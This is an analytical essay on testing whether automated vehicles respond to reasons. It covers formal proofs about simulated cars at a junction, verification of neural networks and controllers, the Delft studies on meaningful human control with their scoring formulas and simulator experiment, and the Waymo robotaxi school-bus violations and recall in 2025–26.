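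A "might" question corresponds to weak responsiveness, which requires only one suitable scenario, and a "would" question corresponds to strong responsiveness. Lewis's "would" concerns the situations most similar to the actual one. Judson and colleagues considered measuring similarity but thought a good measure would be extremely hard to define, so they let the investigator choose the range of situations. The investigator must check that this range contains at least one possible situation, because if φ contradicts itself, there can be no counterexample and every "would" claim about the car comes out true.

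### Three cars at a junction

In the main example, a car enters a junction without the right of way because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on, and they collide. Judson and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three versions of the first car in a toy driving simulator, each with different rewards. They rewarded the "standard" car for speed and penalised it heavily for crashing. They rewarded the "impatient" car for speed without penalising crashes, and rewarded the "pathological" car for causing crashes. All three entered the junction, so the crash alone doesn't show which version was driving.

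| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Paths | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 4 s |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car was signalling? | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 8 s |
| Would it have moved whatever the signal and for every position from 1.0 to 1.5? | No | Yes | No | 19 | 166–220 s |

The second question separates the standard car from the other two, because a different signal would have kept the standard car waiting. The third separates the impatient car from the pathological one. Judson and colleagues expected the pathological car to hold back at times to lure the other driver into the junction. The "no" in the table fits this, but it shows only that some combination of position and signal would have kept the car still. To see whether the car would have stayed still to lure the other driver, the investigator has to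 look at the counterexample the solver returns.

The answers for the impatient car apply to every case they cover. If the program stores the position as a 64-bit number, there are about 2 million billion positions between 1.0 and 1.5. Running the program once for each position and signal, at a million runs a second, would take more than 200 years. The tool took less than four minutes because it analysed 19 paths instead of individual positions. If the car moved in all of 1,000 randomly drawn cases, a tester could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it would wait in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all such cases.

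The proof also settles whether the car would have responded in some untried scenario within the range, which failed tests leave open. No signal and no position of the other car in that range would have made the impatient car wait, so it was not even weakly responsive to these facts within the range.

The tool analyses the whole program, not just the learned part. In a second example, a program calculates body-mass index from a person's height and weight and passes it to a decision tree, which classifies the person's health risk. The formula requires metric units, but the inputs are in pounds and inches, so the index comes out about 700 times too small. The program therefore classifies a high-risk person as low-risk, and testing the tree alone would not reveal the fault because the tree is correct. The tool took about four seconds to find a weight that would have led to a high-risk result.

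A proof, like a mileage record, applies to only one version of the software. But after an update the investigator can ask the same questions about the new version, which in this example would take minutes rather than millions of miles of driving.

### What the formula leaves out

The manufacturer has to hand over the code, and the investigator has to know that this code was running in the car and that the log is genuine. Judson and colleagues assume both. They warn that a "defeat device" like Volkswagen's could make the analysed behaviour differ from behaviour on the road, and suggest tamper-resistant logs and cryptographic proof of which program ran.

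The tool handles only deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and it doesn't yet support deep neural networks. Computing time also limits its use. Each branch in the code can double the number of paths, so 30 independent branches can produce more than a billion. Loosening the constraints on the other car's position increased the time more than twentyfold, and adding a third car that didn't affect the decision doubled the time without adding paths.

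There is also no model of the surroundings. The investigator changes the situation directly, and everything outside the car stays fixed while the program decides. The answer therefore shows what the car would have decided, but not whether it would have crashed. Proving that a crash would not have happened would require equations for the brakes, the road and the other driver, and any error in them would carry over into the conclusion, as it does in a simulator. Changing the situation directly can also produce an impossible one. If the program remembers where the other car was a moment ago and the investigator changes only that car's present position, it will seem to have jumped.

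The most important gap is between the formula, where "pedestrian present" is a value in the program's memory, and the actual street. Judson and colleagues describe an imaginary crash in which a lorry hides a pedestrian from the car, and a roadside system wrongly warns the car of a cyclist. The investigator can ask whether the car would have braked harder if the system had warned it of a pedestrian. If so, much of the blame lies with the roadside system. If neither warning would have made the car brake, the error hardly mattered.

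This works because the investigator knows who was there. Before a crash, nobody can supply the correct label. Even if engineers had proved that Uber's test vehicle would brake for every object labelled "pedestrian" in its path, Elaine Herzberg would still have died, because the software never gave her that label. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, such a proof establishes reactivity but assumes receptivity. To include receptivity, the proof would have to start from the camera image and so cover how a neural network processes it.

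### Proofs about neural networks

In many networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Every such neuron is a two-way branch, so a network with 300 of them could have 2^300 paths, or about 10^90. Verification tools calculate bounds on each neuron's output so that they don't have to follow the paths one by one.

Take a network with two inputs: a, between 1 and 2, and b, between 0 and 1. One neuron receives 2a − b and the other a − 2b, and the network's output is the first neuron's output minus the second's. A tool could prove that the result is always positive as follows:

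1. The first neuron outputs between 1 and 4, and the second between 0 and 2.
2. The result must therefore lie between 1 − 2 = −1 and 4 − 0 = 4. These bounds are too loose, because they ignore the fact that both neurons depend on the same inputs.
3. The tool splits the problem in two. If a − 2b is positive, the result is (2a − b) − (a − 2b) = a + b, which is at least 1. Otherwise the second neuron outputs 0 and the result is 2a − b, which is also at least 1.

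The tool that won the main annual competition in 2025 and 2026 combines more refined bounds with splitting of this kind. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the networks in that year's problems, which included these:

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
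| Classifying small images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 |
| Sorting small images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems set, and a tool scores nothing for a problem if it runs out of time. The limit was 100 seconds for each of the 100-class images. A year later, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still called neural network verification an open problem.

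The aircraft problems concern ranges of speeds, distances and angles, which are meaningful to a pilot. For images, the usual question is whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. In the vision-transformer problems, each colour value may change by up to 1/255, or one brightness level. This allows roughly 10^1,465 different images, and a proof covers them all. The proof therefore extends a single test result to every image in that range, which a coverage score can't do. But a person could hardly tell these images apart, and a proof that a stop sign keeps its label under such changes doesn't apply if a branch covers half the sign.

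One set of problems in Kaulen and colleagues' list is closer to real driving. A generator network turns five numbers, a distance and four that vary the surroundings, into a camera image with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The tool has to prove that the estimate is nearly right for every combination of the five numbers within small ranges. An engineer could try to specify "pedestrian ahead" in the same way. The proof would then cover every pedestrian image the generator can produce within those ranges, but its relevance to real pedestrians would depend on how well the generator represents them.

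Even a correct proof can fail to hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Ladner and colleagues therefore warn that a result very close to the boundary may depend on the details of execution. The solver in the junction example avoids this problem by using the computer's rounded numbers in the proof. Verification tools can also have bugs. One set of problems in the 2025 competition consists entirely of false claims with counterexamples that are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof of any of these claims is probably faulty.

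### Learned controllers in motion

A network that controls a vehicle affects its own next input, so a proof has to cover the vehicle's behavior over time. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare tools that do this by calculating a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach.

In one problem, a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car following another, which suddenly slows down. The starting gap may be anything from 79 to 100 metres, and both starting speeds may vary slightly. The gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The tool CORA took about three seconds to prove that the gap stays above this limit for five seconds from every starting state in the range. But the controller receives the exact gap and speeds, not a camera image, and the car ahead slows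 in only one way. The proof therefore assumes accurate perception, as a proof about labels does.

CORA attempted 23 tasks in all, including some involving aircraft and pendulums. It proved 14 claims, refuted seven and left two undecided. One of the proofs covered a smaller range of starting states than the organisers had set. One undecided case was a spacecraft controller with two layers of 256 neurons. Its simulated flights looked stable, but the calculated set of possible states grew too large to prove anything, so the result counts neither for nor against the controller.

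Developers can train a controller to be easier to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller but only 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Sasaki and colleagues say, however, that obstacles still keep these methods from working on the very large networks in many real applications. Models that drive from camera images, such as those tested in *ReactBench-AD*, are far larger than the navigation controllers.

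### Sampling the allowed changes

When a proof isn't feasible, a tester can still describe the possible situations precisely and sample from them. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that make predictions about people. The tester specifies which features of a case can change, in which direction, and how those changes affect other features. For example, someone's number of past arrests can't fall to zero while their number of past convictions stays at three. The program then draws allowed changes at random and runs the model on each. The method works without access to the model's code.

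They define responsiveness as a probability:

responsiveness = P(an allowed change leads to the target prediction)

If none of the random changes leads to the target, the zero-failure calculation applies, with changes in place of miles. The tester needs 29 samples to be 95 per cent confident that responsiveness is below 10 per cent, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1 per cent. Unlike a proof, sampling can miss a small region of changes that lead to the target. If one allowed change in a million leads there, 299 samples have a 0.03 per cent chance of including one.

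Cheon and colleagues used this method on a model that predicts whether people released from prison in New York State will be arrested again within three years. For 17.3 per cent of those predicted to be rearrested, the prediction was effectively fixed, even if their criminal record could be cleared. The model relied mainly on age at release and a record of drug abuse.

The result depends heavily on how the allowed changes are described. In another experiment, the researchers looked for a model that could identify automated Twitter accounts and that the accounts' owners couldn't easily fool. When they checked a model using a simplified description of what owners could change, it passed, and none of its predictions appeared to be gameable. With a more faithful description, 57.1 per cent of its predictions could be gamed.

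"Responsiveness" here means only that a prediction can change, which is less than responding to a reason. A bot detector that an owner can fool by posting more often is highly responsive in this sense, but that responsiveness is a flaw. A model that changes its prediction for no good reason, like McKenna's agent who helps people in Yankees caps, is also responsive in this sense. *Reliable Models via Responsiveness Verification* describes the method as a type of sensitivity analysis, which is a better name for it.

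A tester could still use the method to look for responses to reasons. Responsiveness should be close to 100 per cent when a set of changes adds a pedestrian to the road and the target is braking, and close to zero when the changes affect only her clothes and the target is failing to brake. The method doesn't determine which facts are reasons or what they require, so the tester has to decide.

### Does inspection show that a system is fit for use?

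*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues against the common view that nobody should rely on an AI system in sensitive work until someone can explain how it works inside. The paper values evidence from a system's internals, because it can reveal failures that tests miss, but denies that this evidence should decide whether to permit a particular use. It argues that permission also requires a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring, someone who is accountable, a way for those affected to object, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Strength in one of these can't make up for the lack of another.

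They also argue that a system may register a fact internally without acting on it. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal representations revealed a hazard and how well its output did. ReCogDrive seems to have had the same problem, since its image component probably registered obstacles that did not affect its planned paths. An inspector who found a "pedestrian" feature inside a network would therefore have evidence of receptivity but not of reactivity.

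This argument is weaker against a proof like the one for the impatient car, which runs from the program's inputs to its decision. Konrad and colleagues accept that formal checks are decisive, but they rightly limit this to the formal system that specifies the checks. A proof can show what a planner does when something is labelled "pedestrian", but only tests with real sensors can show how often a person in the street receives that label.

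They also point out that societies license surgeons without a theory of how surgeons think, relying on examinations, supervised practice and the power to revoke a licence. This argument is persuasive about who should give permission and on what terms, but less so about evidence. Examiners who watch a surgeon perform fifty operations can expect her to cope with the fifty-first because they know a lot about how people learn and where they tend to go wrong. Examiners have no such knowledge about a new driving network, and many different rules would fit any record of its behaviour. Evidence from the network's internals can provide some of that missing knowledge, so it matters more for a car than for a surgeon.

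## Measuring reason tracking directly: the Delft studies

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road where double yellow lines forbid overtaking. The other lane is empty, and the passenger has to get to a meeting. The car could follow the cyclist or cross the lines to pass, and it could do either without crashing. Both choices would pass a test for collisions, and only following would pass a test for traffic rules. But many people would think that a car that trailed a cyclist for miles beside an empty lane was ignoring good reasons to pass.

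Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to test reason tracking directly. Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, brings much of this work together. In it, Suryana asks experts which reasons should count, turns those reasons into a score for a planned path, and studies whether drivers' opinions and behaviour can show that a car is tracking reasons.

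### Which reasons experts would count

UN Regulation 157 uses a model driver to determine which collisions a car should have avoided. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, point out that such models cover situations where everybody benefits from the same behaviour. When the car is behind the cyclist, people's interests conflict, so a tester first has to find out what the car should do.

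Suryana interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the UK and one in Israel. Suryana asked them what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and the reasons they gave fell into 13 categories, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort and fairness. The last four interviews added no new category.

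The researchers also sorted the reasons into four levels, from moral principles down to moment-by-moment control of the car. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well coders agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa reached 0.77 for moral reasons, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons, such as planning an efficient trip, and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones, such as braking. The coders settled their differences by discussion. Still, a tester checking whether a car responds to reasons at every level would have trouble saying which level a reason belongs to.

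The experts then watched a video of the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines. Only one, a specialist in the law of automated vehicles, said explicitly that the car should stay behind. Several others thought it should overtake, because waiting would hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger and stress the cyclist by keeping a car close behind. One expert expected the car to follow in order to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another wanted it to overtake because disrupting traffic is also risky.

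Finally, the experts ranked three people's intentions. The passenger wanted to get to the office on time, the cyclist wanted a safe distance from the car, and the policymaker wanted the car and the cyclist to keep to their lanes for everyone's safety.

| Whose intentions | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

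The eighteenth expert refused to rank them, believing that legal and safety duties should decide the matter, not a trade-off between preferences.

Suryana derives three principles from these answers. The safety of the most vulnerable road user comes first. The car should obey the law by default, but it may depart from it within narrow limits if it can do so safely. Any such departure must serve the public and not just the car's occupants.

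The ranking depends partly on how the researchers described the three people. They gave the passenger a reason of convenience and gave the other two people reasons of safety. A passenger on the way to hospital might have ranked higher. Suryana also warns that the experts' views are mainly Western, and suggests that later studies include regulators, insurers and urban planners.

### Turning reasons into a score

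A car's planning software usually compares several possible paths. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score each path by how well it fits the reasons of the people concerned. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each reason b of each person i, a formula gives the path a value between 0 and 1 at every moment. The average over the whole path is F_ib.
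2. Each person's score is a weighted average over that person's reasons: S_i = Σ α_ib × F_ib, where the weights α_ib add up to 1.
3. The path's total score is S = B × Σ w_i × S_i. The weights w_i say how much each person counts and also add up to 1. B is a "balance" factor, which is 1 when everyone counts equally and 0 when someone doesn't count at all.

In the cyclist example, each person has one reason. With the thresholds that Suryana uses in an earlier chapter, the formulas are:

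- Policymaker: 1 while the car is in its own lane, and e^(−0.2x) when it is x metres over the centre line.
- Driver (the person in the car): 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After t seconds, it is e^(−0.2(t − 10)) for as long as the car is that close.
- Cyclist: 1 while the car is more than 8 metres away. At a smaller distance of d metres, it is e^(−0.2(8 − d)), and once the car has been that close for more than 5 seconds, a similar penalty for time reduces it further.

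Take three paths with the following scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total, equal weights | Total, cyclist's weight 0.6 and the others' 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake close to the cyclist | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Overtake with a wide gap | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

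The totals leave out B. With equal weights, the close overtake scores best by a small margin. If the cyclist's weight rises above 0.4 and the other two people share the rest equally, the wide overtake scores best. Staying behind scores best only if the policymaker's weight is above about 0.9.

The researchers' own simulation of four paths gave a similar result. With equal weights, the overtake with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which path scored highest.

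The balance factor, B, can't favor one path over another, although it is meant to stop anyone from being ignored, because it depends only on the weights and multiplies every path's score by the same number. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the published formula gives B = 0.40 (the paper prints 0.487), and the wide overtake still scores higher than the close one. If someone's weight is zero, every path scores zero and the method can't choose between them. The person who sets the weights can therefore use B to spot an imbalance, but B doesn't protect a cyclist from a path that treats her badly.

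A minimum score for each person would protect her better, and another chapter of the dissertation uses one. A supervisor program monitors the scores as the car drives and requests a new path when anyone's score falls below 0.7. In the simulation without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, it overtook after about 11.5 seconds and reached its goal in 18. In the invented example, a minimum of 0.7 for everyone would rule out both staying behind and the close overtake, whatever the weights.

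The scores are meant to make conflicts between reasons visible. Suryana does not claim that the car should break the law whenever the score favours it, and designers who want strict obedience can give the policymaker more weight. Suryana also says nobody has yet built the experts' order of priorities into the scoring. In the supervisor's simulation, the driver's score fell below 0.7 and triggered the overtake, although no expert had ranked the passenger first.

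### What people want and what they have reason to want

The driver's formula is based on research into how impatient people become when they have to wait, which raises the question of whether a car should track motivating or normative reasons. Veluwenkamp argues for normative reasons by appealing to the theory of responsibility from which the tracking condition comes. An addict who takes a drug acts on a motivating reason, since he wants the drug and believes it will give him a high. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, he would have control. He doesn't, because he is unable to act on his good reasons to stop, so the theory must be about normative reasons.

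If Veluwenkamp is right, a tester can't use what passengers say they want as the pass criterion. A passenger who knows the facts may still misjudge what those facts require. He may see the cyclist, for example, and think half a metre is plenty of room.

Suryana follows Veluwenkamp in defining reasons as normative, but the ranking task asked about people's intentions. The dissertation treats these as stand-ins for reasons because experts would find the wording clearer. Experts could reject a bad intention, and they did something like that when they ranked the passenger last. The driver's score has no such check, and although impatience can be a sign that someone is losing important time, a calm passenger on the way to hospital may have far more reason to hurry than an irritable one on the way to the shops.

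The formula lowers the driver's score only while the car is within 12 metres of the cyclist, so it doesn't measure delay directly. A car that followed at 13 metres would score a perfect 1 with all three people for as long as it stayed there, even if the passenger missed the meeting. No overtake that came within 8 metres of the cyclist could score higher. The score would then track the distance between the car and the bicycle, much as the wolf classifier tracked snow.

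Averaging over time causes a more serious problem. Suppose a path lasts 20 seconds and the car is within 8 metres of the cyclist for only one second, passing a metre away. The formula gives the cyclist a value of 0.25 for that second and an average of 0.962 for the whole path. If the car hit her instead, at a distance of zero, the average would still be 0.960. The planning software in the simulation avoids collisions separately, so it wouldn't choose such a path. But the score hardly reflects the reason that most of the experts put first. Using the worst moment instead of the average would fix this, and Suryana notes that there are other ways to combine the moments.

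Dividing the weight among people is also odd. The cyclist's safety is a reason for the driver and the policymaker too, not a private interest that competes with theirs. With equal weights, adding a fourth person, such as a motorist waiting behind, would cut the cyclist's share from a third to a quarter, although she would be in just as much danger.

A criterion closer to the experts' principles would apply the reasons in order. It would first reject any path that brings the car too close to the cyclist at any moment, then allow a breach of the law only for reasons the public could accept, and finally use the passenger's convenience to choose among the remaining paths. Somebody would still have to set the minimum distance based on what endangers cyclists, which a survey of passengers' wishes wouldn't establish.

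### Asking drivers about their cars

Another approach is to ask these systems' users. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Both systems steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must supervise them and remains responsible. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) had earlier considered how tracking relates to drivers' sense of safety and trust in the car.

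Suryana concludes that tracking and tracing are both reflected in drivers' experience of safety, trust, responsibility and readiness to intervene, and that this experience changes as they drive. One proposition published with the dissertation, based on the chapters about Tesla users, is that drivers keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially dangerous. If so, a car that drives well will tend to weaken the sense of responsibility its drivers are supposed to keep.

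Interviews can reveal reasons that no engineer thought of, and they cover far more kinds of road than a simulator does. But a driver's satisfaction is weak evidence that the car tracks reasons. Someone in a hurry may be delighted when the car squeezes past a cyclist, and may complain when it waits for a pedestrian he hasn't noticed. In both cases he misjudges the car, and the interviews don't include the cyclist's or the pedestrian's view. As a later Delft study points out, the interviewers also didn't design their questions to measure meaningful human control.

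### A steering wheel that pushes back

That study put drivers in a simulator, so that the researchers could compare what drivers felt with what they did. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the university community. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, each drove a winding country road at a fixed 50 km/h and had to overtake slower traffic by steering into the oncoming lane. The simulated car could steer itself in two ways:

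- Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both push on the steering wheel all the time, and the car responds to the combined force.
- Under traded control, the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough, and then gives up control completely. It starts to take over again when the driver has stopped pushing for more than a second.

Each participant drove once manually and then four times in each mode. At some point in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him, and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened. After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle".

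The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and measurements of the drive. For example, they expected people who reacted faster to feel more in control, and people who fought the steering wheel to feel less understood.

| What participants rated | Links predicted | Links confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | 5 | 0 |
| The car understood my intentions | 2 | 1 |
| I understood the car | 2 | 0 |
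| We were working together | 4 | 0 |
| I felt responsible | 2 | 0 |

The confirmed link was that people felt less understood when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). With 15 tests at the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce 0.75 significant results on average. But this result passes a strict correction for the number of tests, which requires p below about 0.003.

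Contrary to the prediction, people felt more in control when they reacted later to the car's failure (p = 0.014). This result would not remain significant after the same statistical correction, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, complacency doesn't explain it well, because people using shared control both reacted faster and rated their control higher. George and colleagues suggest that people who react late have to make a bigger correction, which gives them a stronger sense of having done something. A tester who relied on the ratings would then prefer the drives in which the motorcyclist had been in more danger.

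Shared control did better than traded control on several measurements. Drivers reacted sooner, pushed less hard and left more time before a possible collision. They also took over more often, but the researchers counted any new conflict between the two forces as a takeover under shared control, and only a push strong enough to switch the automation off under traded control. They also defined the start of a reaction differently in each mode, so some of the difference in takeover frequency and reaction time may come from the definitions.

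The study's design provides the most useful result for judging whether participants' opinions are evidence of tracking. The automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, and its settings never adapted to the driver. Tracking requires that the automation would have aimed for a different path if the driver had intended something else, but it would have aimed for exactly the same one. Some participants still said it had anticipated their intentions. George and colleagues accept that the rating shows how well the design happened to fit people's expectations, not whether the car responded to what they intended.

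One could object that the driver is part of the mechanism too. The car and driver together responded to the motorcyclist whenever the driver steered away from him, and a wheel that is easy to overrule makes that more likely, which is a good reason to study how the wheel feels. But then the tester should measure whether the car and driver avoid the motorcyclist. The driver's feeling of being understood is at best indirect evidence of that.

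### Events, and the people responsible for them

Suryana concludes from the simulator experiment that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. Tracing requires someone who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

The claim about events is plausible, since a conflict over the steering wheel happens at a definite moment and its cause is often visible in the recording. The experiment supports it only modestly. George and colleagues averaged the conflict over each whole drive (about 103 seconds), so the link they confirmed does not show which events made people feel misunderstood. Participants did mention particular moments in their written answers, such as the car returning to its lane too early, and the researchers recommend that future studies analyse the data event by event.

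Even at a single moment, conflict shows only that the driver and the automation disagreed. In this experiment, the driver was right about the motorcyclist by design. If a driver drifts towards a cyclist in his blind spot and the car steers him back, the conflict is just as large, but the car is the one responding to the reason. George and colleagues say that future experiments should include cases in which the automation does better than the human. Until they do, low conflict can't serve as a pass criterion, because a car could pass by agreeing with its driver even when he is wrong.

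The claim about tracing is better supported by argument than by the data. Neither the number of takeovers (p = 0.90) nor how far the car strayed from its planned path (p = 0.77) predicted how responsible people felt. With 24 participants, a real link could easily have gone undetected. The researchers had also told everyone to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and responsibility ratings were high in both modes, which left less variation to explain. But two drivers can move the wheel in exactly the same way when one understands the system's limits and the other has grabbed the wheel in fright. A recording of their movements wouldn't show this difference, so to find out what a driver knew, an investigator needs evidence about training, instructions and what the company promised.

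This division of labour fits Veluwenkamp's view. Some supporters of meaningful human control hope to find out who is responsible by asking whose reasons the car tracks. He replies that this can't work if reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The risk to the cyclist is a reason for the driver, the designer and the regulator alike, so the car's response to it doesn't show which of them is responsible. Supporters could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, or track motivating reasons after all, but he thinks it most plausible to leave responsibility to the tracing condition. A test of reason tracking then only needs to show whether the car responds to the right facts.

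George and colleagues present their experiment mainly as a demonstration of a method. They warn that the sample was small and uniform, that people may take more risks in a simulator, and that drivers could not brake or accelerate. They also say that feeling in control doesn't show that a person is in control.

### From one cyclist to the next

Even if a car's behaviour perfectly matched the experts' reasons on this one road, that would be little evidence of how well it would match them on other roads. A car programmed to overtake any slow object after 12 seconds would have behaved much like the one with the supervisor. To tell the two apart, a tester has to change the reasons and keep everything else the same. If a lorry is coming the other way, the car should wait. If the taxi is empty, nobody inside is late, so there is less reason to cross the lines. The driver's formula would fail this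 last test because it counts waiting time whether or not anyone is in the car.

The interviews show which facts a test should vary, because the experts' answers depended on the local law, on whether a human could take over, and on the traffic. One said that British drivers may cross the lines to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, so the same manoeuvre could be legal in one country and illegal in another. Suryana acknowledges that the supervisor's fixed thresholds don't capture how a driver judges oncoming traffic or a hidden dip in a hilly road, and that researchers have yet to test whether the experts' priorities hold in other situations.

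With an explicit score, anyone can work out which behaviour would score best in a situation that has never occurred, as with the car that follows at 13 metres, and correct the formula before a car uses it. This is an advantage over a driver's opinion or a network trained on human driving. But the calculation takes the distance to the cyclist as given, and on the road that distance comes from perception software, which may not have detected her.

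## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. On an undivided road in Texas, drivers coming from either direction must stop and stay stopped while the signals are on. This rule makes clear what a car should do, whereas the Delft researchers interviewed experts to find out what a car should do about the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines. Yet Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in the school year that began in August 2025. The case is unusually well documented because the buses carry cameras and two federal agencies have investigated.

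### Atlanta, Austin and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi with no human supervisor on board pulled out of an Atlanta side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the bus's left side. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry on 17 October after a media report. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and that earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely.

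Waymo said, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, that the bus partly blocked a driveway and the car could not see the lights or the stop sign. That may be why the car set off. But most drivers who saw children climbing out of a school bus would assume that the lights on the far side were flashing. The lights are the usual indication of a reason to stop, so a system that responds only to them misses the reason when they are out of view.

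The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its own buses. A district police officer says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, but the cameras had recorded repeated violations. By 20 November the district had counted 19 since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road. The district's lawyers described these violations in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) and demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school.

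They also pointed out that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had written to say that software updates were in place, and concluded that the updates were clearly not working. But Waymo began installing the new software on 5 November and finished on 17 November, so some of the five cars may still have been running the old version. Checking this would require each car's software version, which NHTSA later requested.

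On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had paused its service, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but none had to visit a garage because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them.

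### One reason against another

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a design meant to keep the company's cars out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking that bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. Then a software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software began to classify its own car as in the way when it was not.

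On this account, the cars had registered the bus as a reason to stop and had begun to act on it, but a second reason overrode the first. The second reason was mistaken, because a bus that is loading children isn't trying to move. The new release could change how the cars behaved around school buses without changing the rules for them, so earlier tests of those rules might no longer have held even if the update left the rules alone.

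Tests that presented one reason at a time would not have revealed this failure, because a car might have waited correctly for every school bus on an otherwise empty street and made way correctly for every priority vehicle, yet still have failed when it seemed to face both demands at once. Both demands can come from the same bus, so a tester who listed pairs of objects instead of pairs of reasons might not have thought of the combination.

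The fault may not explain all the Austin violations. Waymo attributes 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations are not among them. Some of these may not have led to a citation, but others may have had a different cause that the repair would not have fixed.

Waymo also says that no collisions resulted and that the sensors and software for detecting people kept working while a car drove past a bus. A car that ignored the stop arm might therefore still have braked for a child, but this safeguard can't replace stopping. The law makes drivers wait because a child may come out from behind the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see her. At 15 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 6.6 metres to stop, so it would hit a child who appeared five metres ahead,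 however good its sensors were.

### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December, the Austin school district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered Waymo a parking lot and buses for further tests. He supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. For four hours, his staff did whatever Waymo's people asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

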